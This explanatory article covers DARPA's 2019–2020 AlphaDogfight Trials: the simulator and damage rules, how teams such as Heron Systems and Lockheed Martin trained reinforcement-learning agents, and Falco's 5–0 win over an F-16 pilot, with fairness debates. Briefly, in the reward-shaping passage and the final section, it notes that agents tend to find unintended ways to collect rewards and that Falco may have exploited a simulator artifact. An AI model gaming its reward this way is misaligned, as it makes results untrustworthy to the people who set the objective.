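# The DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials (2019–2020) and Heron Systems' 5–0 Win over an F-16 Pilot

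## What were the AlphaDogfight Trials, and what were the rules?

On 20 August 2020, Falco, an artificial-intelligence program from the small American company Heron Systems, beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a series of simulated dogfights. The match was the last event of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in which eight teams spent just under a year building programs to fly a simulated fighter jet in one-on-one gun combat. A dogfight, or within-visual-range combat, is close air combat in which each aircraft manoeuvres to aim its weapons at the other.

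The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the Trials to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which aimed to build pilots' trust in software. DARPA wanted pilots to hand split-second flying to software and concentrate on directing a group of aircraft, many of them uncrewed. It did not expect them to do that until they had seen the software handle a hard fight. In its announcement of ACE, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA acknowledged that it expected dogfights to be rare in future. But new fighter pilots still learn to dogfight because it sharpens their flying and shows others how far to trust them, and DARPA proposed to test software the same way.

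The dogfight was also a convenient first problem because it has a clear objective, a measurable outcome and limits set by the physics of the aircraft. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind ACE, called it "a closed-world problem" in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. He contrasted it with managing a whole battle, which he thought was still a long way off for machines. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) explain that ACE started with close combat because pilots have to master its basics before they go on to escort missions or attacks on air defences. Most of these authors worked on Lockheed Martin's entry, but one of them, Daniel Javorsek, was the Air Force officer who managed ACE for DARPA.

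The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland, built the simulator and ran the events. According to DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, which is APL's own account, the Trials were to answer three questions:

1. Can an AI algorithm learn within-visual-range air combat?
2. Can DARPA engage a diverse set of companies, including some that are not traditional defence contractors?
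3. Can a novel programme structure speed up the development of new AI technologies?

The first question is about flying, and the other two are about how a government buys technology. Those two explain much of the Trials' format: a shared simulator made largely from free software, repeated public tests, and a finale staged like a sports broadcast.

### The teams and the calendar

A research consortium issued the call for proposals in the summer of 2019. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round* (2020), DARPA chose eight teams that August. The agency published their names in October (DARPA, 2019).

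The eight teams varied widely in size and background. Lockheed Martin, the largest, makes the F-16. Aurora Flight Sciences, owned by Boeing, developed uncrewed aircraft. The Georgia Tech Research Institute is the applied research arm of a university, and Perspecta Labs was the research arm of a contractor that ran computer systems for the government. SoarTech, a Michigan company, had long built AI for military training. EpiSci (also known as EpiSys Science), PhysicsAI and Heron Systems were small AI firms. One of the eight had a staff of four, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

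Heron was small but not a start-up. The company was founded in 1993 and was based near a naval air station in Maryland, according to Defense Daily's *Heron Systems Wins Crown in DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. DeMay and colleagues count it among the firms that were not traditional partners of the Department of Defense, although a Johns Hopkins APL press release called it a "Maryland-based defense contractor".

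DARPA offered no prize money. Javorsek called the match against a human pilot the "grand prize", and the teams could also show their work to possible military customers. The Trials were related to ACE but not formally part of it. ACE was about to invite bids for algorithm development, but DARPA did not require bidders to have entered the Trials. DeMay and colleagues judged that the competition was enough motivation, and that a conventional contract with one delivery at the end would probably have produced less.

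Trial 1 was an exhibition, held at APL on 19–21 November 2019 in simulated F-15s. The teams flew their agents, the AI programs that control the simulated aircraft, against opponents that APL had written, and APL found out whether its simulator worked at scale. Many of the agents could barely keep the aircraft under control. Trial 2, on 28–30 January 2020, was the first ranked event. The opponents were harder, and DARPA replaced the F-15 with the F-16, partly to match its plans for ACE and partly to show that the methods would carry over to another aircraft. By then, Javorsek told Aviation Week, the agents' flying looked to pilots a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres (BFM), the standard one-on-one manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn. The dates come from DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020), and APL's account agrees on the months. DARPA later put Trial 1 in October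 2019, apparently by mistake.

The finale was planned for spring 2020 in Nevada, ending at Nellis Air Force Base before an audience of fighter pilots, but the pandemic led DARPA to postpone it to August. In the meantime, APL held an online scrimmage on 18 May, known as Trial 2.5, in which the teams' agents fought one another instead of APL's opponents. Another scrimmage followed in July. In early August, DARPA moved the finale online, as it announced in *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020).

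Trial 3 ran on 18–20 August 2020, and APL streamed it live from Maryland. On the first day, each team's agent flew against five APL opponents. On the second day, the eight agents played a round robin. On the third, the best four met in a knockout, and the winner then faced the F-16 pilot. Experts in air combat and AI commented from a studio desk modelled on an American sports programme. The recording had drawn more than 440,000 views on YouTube by the time DeMay and colleagues wrote their account.

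### The simulated fight

The simulator's core was JSBSim, an open-source flight model that calculates how an aircraft moves in three directions and rotates about three axes in response to its controls. APL extended an existing training environment, which used JSBSim for a single aircraft, so that two F-16s could fight in it.

Each fight ran as a loop that could repeat up to 50 times per simulated second. The simulator sent both agents a description of the current situation, and each agent returned four commands, for the ailerons (which roll the aircraft), the elevator (which pitches the nose up or down), the rudder (which swings the nose left or right) and the throttle. JSBSim then calculated where both aircraft would be a fraction of a second later, and the simulator checked whether either had taken damage. The program was not tied to a real clock, so in training it ran much faster than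 real time, and an agent could fit many fights into a day.

Each agent received its own aircraft's position, velocity, acceleration, attitude (the direction the aircraft points and how far it is banked), fuel, thrust and remaining health, along with its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. All of this data was exact, with no simulated sensor error. This is called perfect state information, and no pilot or radar has it in a real fight.

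A fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, or in a draw after 300 simulated seconds. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, a limit pilots call a hard deck. In real training, the hard deck is an imaginary ground level that leaves room for mistakes. It is usually 5,000 feet, according to a Navy squadron commander in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, so the Trials allowed fighting much closer to the ground than pilots practise.

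An agent in the trials damaged its opponent automatically for as long as the opponent was inside the agent's weapons engagement zone, a narrow cone that reached from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the aircraft's nose. The agent had no trigger to pull and did not have to aim bullets ahead of a moving target. Ben Bell, who led Falco's development at Heron, told Aviation Week that the trigger was left out because chances to fire come up so rarely in training that an agent would have very little data for learning when to pull it.

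Damage built up faster at close range. With *d* as the distance between the two aircraft in feet, Pope and colleagues give the rate as

damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500, for *d* between 500 and 3,000

and as zero at any other distance. At 500 feet the rate is 1 unit per second, at 1,000 feet it is 0.8, and at 2,000 feet 0.4. An agent shooting from 2,000 feet thus had to hold its aim two and a half times as long as one at 500 feet to do the same harm. Closer than 500 feet it did none at all.

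The formula also gives the damage from a single head-on pass. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other, closing at a steady *v* feet per second, and one keeps the other in its cone all the way from 3,000 feet to 500. The total damage is 1250/*v* units. At 1,250 feet per second, or roughly 370 knots for each aircraft, the pass takes two seconds and does one unit of damage. Pope and colleagues do not state how much health an aircraft began with. If it was one unit, as the scale of the formula suggests, one such pass was enough to win.

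The sources appear to disagree about the cone's width. Pope and colleagues give it an aperture of 2 degrees, while Bell spoke of a "one degree cone" in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. Most likely, the first figure is the full width of the cone and the second is the angle from its centre line to its edge. Lockheed Martin's training set-up supports this reading, since its agent earned a reward for a shot only when the opponent was within 1 degree of its nose. (The penalty for being in the opponent's sights began at about 2 degrees, but it set in more gradually, so it may have included a safety margin.) On this reading, the cone was about 105 feet across at its far end. At 500 feet, where shots did the most damage and aim had to be most precise, it was only about 17 feet across, roughly half the wingspan of an F-16.

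### The practice opponents, and how a program learns to dogfight

APL wrote a series of increasingly difficult opponents for the teams to fight before they fought each other. It handed these out before Trial 1 and kept updating them. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile, and did not react to anything. Rosie made small changes of height and speed on a timer. Some of the other basic opponents reacted according to rules that a programmer had tuned by hand. For example, if the target was more than ten miles away and not far off the nose, the program flew straight at it at full speed.

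BUD FSM was a more advanced opponent that stood in for a novice pilot. FSM stands for "finite-state machine", a program that sorts the situation into one of a few categories and runs the response written for that category, so it can do only what its programmers thought of. For example, such a program could brake hard when it detected an opponent closing from behind, so that the pursuer would shoot past.

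APL's best opponent, AlphaMav0, had no such script. APL trained it by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and the simulator returns the new situation and a positive or negative reward. Over many repetitions, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward by the end of the fight. The Georgia Tech team compared the method to training a pet dog (GTRI, 2020). The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the form APL used, a neural network holds the policy, so the agent can respond sensibly to situations it has not met in exactly that form.

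Dogfighting suits reinforcement learning because the rules are fixed and the simulator is fast. But the simulator rewarded only damage, and an untrained agent, which moves the controls more or less at random, rarely gets an opponent into the 2-degree-wide cone where it can do damage. It may therefore never earn a reward to learn from. One remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, such as for pointing at the opponent. DeMay and colleagues were wary of it because agents tend to find unintended ways of collecting those rewards, and because the designers' own ideas about good flying limit what the agent can discover. APL preferred curriculum learning, in which the agent masters an easy version of the task and then moves by stages to the real one.

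The other ingredient was self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. APL's software stored earlier versions of the agent, which no longer changed, and the newest version fought them. Once the newest version won a set share of its fights, the software added a copy of it to the store and made the task one stage harder. The software picked opponents at random but favoured stronger ones, using the Elo ratings familiar from chess to estimate their skill, so weaker versions still appeared occasionally. Variety mattered as much as difficulty, because an agent that meets only one rival can learn to exploit that rival's habits and be helpless against anyone else.

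APL used AlphaMav0 to stand in for an expert, although its training included no flying by human pilots. The competitors were free to use other methods, and their first proposals ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. Aviation Week reported that the agents could not learn during the events, so each one fought with a policy fixed beforehand.

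## How did the agents work, and why did Heron's win the tournament?

Falco led Trial 3 from the first day to the last. On day 1, the agents fought five APL opponents, which ranged from the missile-like Zombie to imitations of fighters and heavy bombers, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated* (2020). Each match in the day 2 round robin had 20 fights, and some started with one aircraft behind the other, so the agents had to defend as well as attack. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* reports that day 1 made up 20 per cent of the qualifying score and day 2 made up 80 per cent. This weighting helped Lockheed Martin, whose agent, PHANG-MAN, came sixth on day 1 but second on day 2. PHANG-MAN qualified second, behind Falco and ahead of PhysicsAI and Aurora.

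The knockout matches on day 3 also had 20 fights each, but all of these started from neutral positions, with neither aircraft at an advantage. DeMay and colleagues give the scores in kills: Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, Heron beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. (The semi-final scores add up to less than 20, presumably because some fights were draws.)

Heron's agent, Falco, was ranked first going into the final, although The War Zone called it "a major upset". In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview*, Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said that Heron was far ahead in April 2020, when the final was originally due to take place, but that the other semi-finalists then caught up. He was not sure that Heron would have won in June or July.

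In the final standings, Aurora came third and PhysicsAI fourth, followed by SoarTech, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, EpiSci and Perspecta Labs. Aviation Today (2020) gives the same order.

### The other teams' methods

Darcey described the teams' approaches in Host's *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. Some teams built expert systems, in which programmers write down pilots' knowledge as rules. Others built hybrids, with one layer for tactics and another for flying. Heron used reinforcement learning for everything, from moving the controls to choosing tactics, and Darcey credited the win to this. He did not say which of the other teams had used which approach.

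Aurora tried most of the range of approaches within a year, according to the company's slides in Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*. It began with proportional navigation, a steering rule long used in missiles, and an expert system that followed rules and objectives designed by pilots. It then trained a neural network, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the two earlier programs among its opponents. Next, Aurora used self-play. The last design listed was a hierarchy in which a master policy sits above specialists for tasks such as "gross acquisition" and "fine acquisition" (presumably turning towards the target and then aiming precisely). Aurora liked this design partly because people could follow what the agent was doing, but acknowledged in the slides that performance and interpretability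 are hard to balance.

The Georgia Tech team interviewed fighter pilots and turned their answers into equations, then trained its agent with rewards for good behaviour. The pilots said the way to win a dogfight is to get behind the opponent and stay there. GTRI later acknowledged that Falco won mostly by other means.

Little public documentation exists on how the other four entries worked. DeMay and colleagues credit PhysicsAI with a novel approach to training but do not describe it. Perspecta's agent fled from APL's AlphaMav on day 1 and tried the same against its rivals on day 2, with little success either time. It is unclear from this behavior whether the agent was following rules or had learned to run away.

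### PHANG-MAN: three specialists and a selector

Lockheed Martin published far more about its agent, PHANG-MAN. According to Pope and colleagues, it consisted of three specialist policies and a selector that chose among them ten times per simulated second. The chosen specialist flew the aircraft, sending 50 commands per second.

- **Control zone** tried to get behind the opponent, into the area where no manoeuvre by the opponent can shake off the pursuer.
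- **Aggressive shooter** attacked from any direction and preferred close shots, which do the most damage but leave the aircraft more open to a counter-attack.
- **Conservative shooter** also attacked from any direction, but it valued near and far shots about equally and tried to avoid being shot at from any distance.

The three policies behaved differently because the team gave them different rewards. Lockheed Martin relied on reward shaping, with advice from pilots, whereas APL had avoided it. The control zone policy earned reward for pointing at the opponent from behind and for closing in, and lost reward for letting the opponent do the same or for flying too low. For the two shooters, the team dropped the term for being behind the opponent but kept a penalty for pointing away from the opponent. Both then learned to attack head-on. The selector's reward depended mainly on shots landed and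 received.

All four policies learned by soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning that trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation, and the actor shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. The word "soft" refers to a bonus for variety. Instead of reward alone, the agent maximises the expected total of

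reward + α × entropy

over the whole fight. Entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its choices, and α sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions until it has good evidence that one is better. Soft actor-critic also stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. That was useful here because the flight model took so much computing that one large cloud machine could run only 21 simulations at a time.

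PHANG-MAN first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, the specialists flying alone, and agents written to imitate other competitors. The agent trained against 30 opponents in addition to self-play, and it met the ones it struggled against more often. Each specialist took up to a month to train. The team then froze the specialists and spent up to a week training the selector on top of them.

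To choose its entry, Lockheed Martin tested 13 versions of the hierarchy in 300 fights each against three of its own agents. The first version, with two specialists, won 52 more fights than it lost. The version that flew in the finale had three specialists and won 134 more than it lost. The tests also showed that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics chip and lose it on another. The chips' outputs differed by only about a millionth, but at 50 commands per second the differences added up. The team solved this by cutting off the later decimal places.

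Researchers have continued to use this kind of hierarchy. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, also uses a high-level policy to control three low-level ones.

### Falco: a simple reward and a large league

Heron also started with soft actor-critic, but its agents stopped improving. After many experiments, the team concluded that the algorithm was holding them back and restarted training with a different one, proximal policy optimisation. Darcey thought the switch happened in February or March 2020.

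In proximal policy optimisation, the agent flies a batch of fights with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It makes those actions more likely, but limits how much the policy can change in one update (hence "proximal"), so that one misleading batch cannot ruin it. It then discards the batch, and the agent flies a new one with the updated policy. This usually takes much more simulated flying than soft actor-critic, but the learning tends to be steadier.

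The switch alone probably doesn't explain the win. Aurora's slides show that its basic agent used the same algorithm, and Heron already had months of experience with what worked when it restarted.

Falco's reward was simple, depending mainly on the angle between its nose and the opponent and on the distance between the two aircraft. Heron put more effort into Falco's training opponents. It used league training, in which an agent learns by fighting a large, varied pool of other agents, and modelled its league on the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Heron's Ben Bell said after the match that the final agent had trained against 102 others with different rewards, neural networks and ways of flying, Tech Monitor reported. The variety kept Falco from specialising in one type of opponent, according to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots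 in VR test flight*.

Heron also wanted Falco to fly smoothly before it learned tactics. Darcey compared this to basketball, where a player who plans to drive to the basket needs the body control to finish. Falco changed its commands about ten times per second, and Bell believed most rivals changed theirs 50 times per second. Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN did use the faster rate, though an early version of its control zone policy had flown at 10 commands per second.

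Bell said in Aviation Today that correcting less often improved Falco's aim because the agent had to line up a path that would keep the opponent in its cone for the next three seconds. Falco's lower decision rate probably made learning easier as well. A full-length fight contains 3,000 decisions at Falco's rate and 15,000 at PHANG-MAN's, so it is easier to tell which of Falco's decisions mattered.

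### How much did Falco train?

Many reports greatly overstated how much Falco had trained. DIGIT reported "over 4 billion simulations", and *AI Versus Ace* described 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years of experience. Fitting 4 billion dogfights into 12 years would leave about a tenth of a second for each.

Each of the four billion training examples was a time step. Darcey told Overt Defense that he thought a step was a tenth of a second of simulated time, which fits Falco's ten commands per second. At that rate, four billion steps come to about 12.7 years. But Darcey also said that the final agent had 31 years of flight time, which would take nearly 10 billion steps. Perhaps the smaller figure was out of date or covered only part of the training. Aviation Week reported "at least" 4 billion training examples, which is consistent with either explanation.

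Thirty-one years of simulated flying is far too short for billions of dogfights. Even if the average fight lasted only ten seconds, there would be time for just under 100 million. If Heron fitted all 31 years into about five weeks of training, its simulators together ran more than 300 times faster than real time.

### Why head-on attacks paid

Pilots try to get behind an opponent because from there they can shoot without being shot at, but this takes time, and a skilled opponent can prevent it. Falco's most common attack was available within seconds. It fired as the two aircraft flew towards the merge, the moment when they meet and pass. Pilots call this a head-on, forward-quarter or high-aspect shot.

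The Trials' damage formula made such shots very effective. A perfectly aimed head-on pass does 1250/*v* units of damage, where *v* is the closing speed in feet per second. The figure comes from adding up the damage rate over the approach from 3,000 feet to 500, with the time spent at each distance proportional to 1/*v*:

(1/*v*) × ∫ (3000 − *x*)/2500 d*x*, from *x* = 500 to 3,000, = 1250/*v*

If both aircraft fly at about 450 knots, they close at 1,520 feet per second. The pass then lasts 1.6 seconds and does 0.82 units of damage. If an undamaged aircraft had a health of 1, the pass would remove about four fifths of it.

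The evidence for that starting value is mixed. Pope and colleagues mention that training fights sometimes ended one step after the first shot. An aircraft could do at most 0.02 units of damage in a step, which lasted a fiftieth of a second, so either its opponent had very little health left or the remark is imprecise. But most fights in the final ended in the first head-on exchange, which would hardly have been possible if full health had been much more than 1.

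Attacking head-on is risky because the opponent can shoot back, but a small, steady advantage in aim can win most of these exchanges, and the Trials counted kills without deducting anything for damage to the winner. Bell told Sandboxx News that Falco gave equal weight to harming its opponent and protecting itself, and that if it estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill as it approached a neutral merge, it would take that chance.

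Nobody at Heron programmed the tactic. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at conventional manoeuvres that they could rarely hold each other in their sights, and many fights ended in draws. Some agents began to win more often by shooting on the way into the merge, and Heron selected the winners. He presented this as what the team thinks happened, but it is plausible, since Falco's reward, as he described it, favoured pointing at a nearby opponent and did not require getting behind it. PHANG-MAN's shooters also learned to attack head-on under a similar reward.

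### Why PHANG-MAN lost the final

Both finalists could attack head-on, so the final depended on which did it better. Pope and colleagues counted 7 per cent more shots by PHANG-MAN than by Falco, but its shots came from farther away on average and did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, PHANG-MAN tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. In most of the fights, PHANG-MAN did not survive the first exchange, and Falco finished with only a little health left.

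The damage formula shows how much of a disadvantage this was. By the time the distance has shrunk to *d* feet, a perfectly aimed pass has done ((3000 − *d*)/2500)² of its total damage. At 800 feet this is 77 per cent. The last 300 feet of the 2,500-foot approach account for almost a quarter of the damage, although they take only about a fifth of a second at 1,520 feet per second. In a slower pass at 1,250 feet per second, with both aircraft at a full health of 1 and aiming perfectly, Falco would do 1 unit of damage and win with 0.23 of its own health remaining, which is close to what Lockheed Martin's team saw.

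The team suspected its training was the cause. The shooters had trained with both aircraft's health multiplied by ten, to make fights last longer and provide more shooting to learn from. A perfect pass at 1,520 feet per second would then remove only 8 per cent of the opponent's health, so a good position for the next pass was worth more than a last burst in the current one. PHANG-MAN also had no information about its opponent's health, so it could not detect when one more hit would win.

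The reward formula that Pope and colleagues published points to a more direct cause, which they do not discuss. The simulator's damage rate kept rising as the distance closed to 500 feet, but PHANG-MAN's reward for a shot fell to half its full value at 1,000 feet and to about 2 per cent at 800. The penalty for being shot at hardly fell over the same distances. If the team trained with the formula as printed, PHANG-MAN could earn almost no reward by shooting inside 800 feet and risked a large penalty by staying there. The same term appears in the rewards of all three specialists and the selector.

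Heron attributed the result to steadier aim. Bell told Aviation Week that both aircraft did damage when they were nose to nose, but PHANG-MAN's nose kept slipping out of line for fractions of a second while Falco's stayed on target. This could be true even though PHANG-MAN took more shots. If Lockheed Martin counted each unbroken period on target as one shot, an unsteady nose would produce more but shorter shots. If it counted total time on target, the two companies' accounts conflict.

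The companies also disagree about the fights that went past the first exchange. Pope and colleagues write that PHANG-MAN could generally reach a better position in those fights and keep it. Darcey recalled that when PHANG-MAN avoided the head-on pass and the fight became a turning contest, Falco could get behind it and shoot.

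## How did Heron's agent beat a human F-16 pilot, and was the match fair?

The pilot who faced Falco on 20 August 2020 flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard. For security reasons, DARPA identified him only by his call sign, Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The course is roughly the Air Force's equivalent of the Navy's Top Gun school. Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020).

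Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset, so he could turn his head to follow his opponent as he would in a real cockpit. APL tried to give him the same information the agent received. With advice from current and former pilots, DeMay and colleagues added the opponent's distance, closing speed and relative altitude to the usual flight display. When the opponent was out of view, an icon pointed towards it. Overt Defense reported that Banger's view flashed red when he was taking damage and blue when he was inflicting it.

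### The five fights

All five fights started from neutral positions at varying altitudes. Justin Mock, a commentator and graduate of the Air Force Weapons School, expected "a really close fight", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

Falco won the first four fights quickly. It turned straight towards Banger and shot at him around the merge, as it had done against the other agents. Banger began by flying much as the Air Force had taught him, then tried to work out how the agent fought and adapt to it. He knew about the head-on attacks from watching the earlier rounds. But Pressman (2020) reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* that when he tried to duck out of the way, Falco twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could. Darcey of Heron recalled that in some fights Banger declined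 the head-on pass and Falco won by conventional manoeuvring.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Banger survived longer in each successive fight. According to DeMay and colleagues, he got past the early merges only in the last fight. Both accounts can be true if he gained a few seconds at a time over the first four.

Before the fifth fight, Banger said on the broadcast that pilots' standard methods were not working and that he was losing "a lot of life" in the first turn. He then changed tactics, making hard turns away from Falco and manoeuvring out of the plane in which the two aircraft were circling, which made it harder for Falco to line up a shot. He pulled as much as 9 g (nine times the force of gravity) at more than 500 miles per hour.

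He also took the fight downwards. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had broken the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, Bell told Aviation Week, and he thought Banger was trying to take advantage of this. But Heron had made avoiding the hard deck a priority for Trial 3, and Falco stayed above it. For a moment Falco could not get its nose low enough to shoot. Within seconds, however, it was behind Banger and inside 3,000 feet, and it finished him off. (The Next Web mentions a descent to 13,000 feet. Aviation Week and a Navy pilot who analysed the match both describe a fight at the hard deck, so 13,000 feet was presumably only part of the way down.)

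Pressman wrote that Falco won all five rounds "in under two minutes", while Aviation Week put the whole match at ten minutes. The figures are consistent if each fight took less than two minutes. Banger did not score a hit in any round.

### Where the "15–0" comes from

Heron's agent won the match 5–0, but some accounts, including *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023), say it beat the pilot 15–0. That figure probably comes from Commander Price, the Navy F/A-18 squadron commander who analysed the match for The War Zone. He counted 15 "valid gun employments", or successful shooting opportunities, by the AI over the five fights and none by the human.

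Price counted fifteen shots in five fights, an average of three per fight, so Falco usually needed more than one burst to win. Sandboxx News likewise describes Falco wearing Banger down over a series of looping merges.

### Lockheed Martin's agent also won 5–0

Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN, like Falco, beat a highly qualified pilot 5–0 at the Trials. The four semi-finalists could each fly a best-of-five match against a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. PHANG-MAN shot from head-on and from the side, and it exploited mistakes by the pilot that let it get behind him.

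It is unclear whether this pilot was Banger, because Pope and colleagues do not name him. In their supplement, they refer to "the human USAF pilot" in matches against the top competitors, which suggests that one man flew them all, and the description fits Banger. But they once write "pilots" in the main text, and Defense Daily described the final trial as a contest against Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps pilots, so others may have flown too.

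PHANG-MAN's result shows that the human's defeat did not depend on one company's agent. PHANG-MAN had a different design and a less aggressive style, and Falco had just beaten it 16–4, yet it also beat the human 5–0. The result does not settle whether the contest was fair, because both agents received exact data and flew in the same simulator under the same damage rules.

### Perfect information

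The most serious objection is that Falco had perfect state information. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* points out that the same program would have lacked "perfect spherical and high-fidelity vision" in a real aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Mock called Falco's aiming "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was still very different from real F-16 combat training.

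APL's display only partly addressed this objection. Banger could see many of the same figures, but he had to find and read them, then turn them into stick movements, all while keeping track of his opponent. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of dogfighting is perceiving what the other pilot is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the opponent's lift, which hint at its next move. Falco received the opponent's orientation as numbers and did not have to judge it by eye. Bell acknowledged that the virtual-reality set-up put the pilot at a disadvantage.

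This matters a lot because Falco's main strength was its aim, which depended on precise data. An error in the opponent's estimated position of 52 feet at 3,000 feet, or 9 feet at 500 feet, would be enough to put a perfectly steady nose off target. We don't know how well Falco would have coped with errors of this size, because it never had to deal with them in the Trials.

Falco also reacted faster than the pilot. It changed its commands about ten times a second, which is quicker than a person can notice a change, decide what to do and move the controls, and it could keep this up without getting distracted. Some coverage exaggerated this speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, wrote that the AI could adjust "on a nanosecond level".

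### Training rules and pilots' habits

Under Air Force training rules, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other in practice fights or shoot at an angle of more than 135 degrees. Pilots normally measure this angle from the target's tail, so the rule excludes shots from within 45 degrees of the target's nose, where Falco did much of its shooting. Price wrote that the Navy also prohibits forward-quarter gunshots in training, because two aircraft pointing at each other can easily collide.

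The Trials had no such rules for either side, and Javorsek said both aircraft were "violating routinely" the limits that apply in training. Banger was therefore free to copy Falco's tactics, but he had spent years learning to avoid them. He told Aviation Week that he might be uncomfortable flying into a position where he could hit something, or taking a high-aspect shot, and that the AI would exploit this.

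Price thought few pilots would consider shooting on the way into the merge. A pilot would have about three seconds to get into the same plane of motion as the target, judge its range and aim ahead of it, while trying not to collide with it. Price considered this a low-probability shot for a human. The Trials' simplified gun made the shot easier, but Banger still had to hold the other aircraft in a very narrow cone while flying straight at it.

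These rules would not apply in a war, so a pilot who loses because of them has arguably revealed a real weakness in how pilots train. But the rules also guard against dangers that exist in combat. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision. A pilot who destroys an enemy at such close range may fly into the wreckage and lose his own engine. A high risk of this might be acceptable for an uncrewed aircraft. Bell said Heron could make the agent more cautious, but also that a tactic can work even if it scares human pilots.

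### Physical strain

Banger did not feel the forces of his manoeuvres, which probably helped him. Price described the last fight as a prolonged "two-circle" fight at 9 g. In a two-circle fight, each aircraft flies its own circle, and the one that turns faster gets its nose onto the other. At 500 miles per hour, a full circle in a level 9-g turn takes about 16 seconds. In a real cockpit, a pilot has to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing throughout the turn to avoid blacking out. Price once went home and took a nap after holding 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds, long enough for roughly two such circles.

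A real fight of this kind would have been harder for Banger because he would have tired, unlike Falco, the agent. The simulator held Falco to the F-16's limits, so it gained no advantage from impossible manoeuvres. A program might turn harder in an aircraft built without room for a person, but the Trials did not test this.

### One opponent and one weapon

The match was one-on-one and allowed only guns. Fighters also carry missiles, and Price stressed that the aim at a real merge is to shoot first with whatever weapon is available. But he did not think missiles would have saved the human pilot. He wrote that tracking a target and judging when to fire are much the same for a missile as for a gun, and he was confident that an AI with the data he gets in his cockpit could take a valid missile shot faster than he could.

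Adding more aircraft would probably have caused Falco more trouble, because it had learned to win duels and had no experience of cooperation. Darcey told Overt Defense that Falco had no way to accept input from a human or anyone else. If it flew with a human wingman against two opponents, it might act as if the wingman would make head-on passes too, and would respond badly when he did not.

### Five fights against one pilot

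Luck is an unlikely explanation for the result, even with only five fights. If Falco and Banger had been evenly matched, Falco would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. The 5–0 score implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that Falco's chance of winning each fight was at least about 55 per cent, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Adding PHANG-MAN's five wins and treating all ten as fights between an agent and an expert raises that minimum to about 74 per cent. These calculations assume that the fights were independent and equally hard, which is only roughly true, because Banger kept changing his tactics.

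The results also don't show how other pilots would have done. Overt Defense reported that the virtual-reality cockpit would move to Nellis Air Force Base, where others could fly against the agents and Banger might get a rematch. DIGIT noted that a program called ALPHA had already beaten an experienced combat instructor in a different simulator in 2016.

More fights might have helped the human more than the machine, because Banger could learn during the event and Falco could not. A fixed policy may have weaknesses that a person can find and exploit repeatedly, given enough time. Scharre gives an example from poker, where human professionals sometimes found situations that the program Libratus handled badly, until its developers corrected them overnight. Banger had only a few minutes of fighting to find a similar weakness.

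### Could Falco have exploited a flaw in the simulator?

Javorsek raised this possibility himself, saying that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" and that the fights had contained "some peculiar behaviors", The Next Web reported. The worry is reasonable because a reinforcement learning agent learns whatever earns reward in the simulator, whether or not it would work in the air. Falco had spent the equivalent of decades in this simulator, while Banger's 2,000 hours were in real aircraft.

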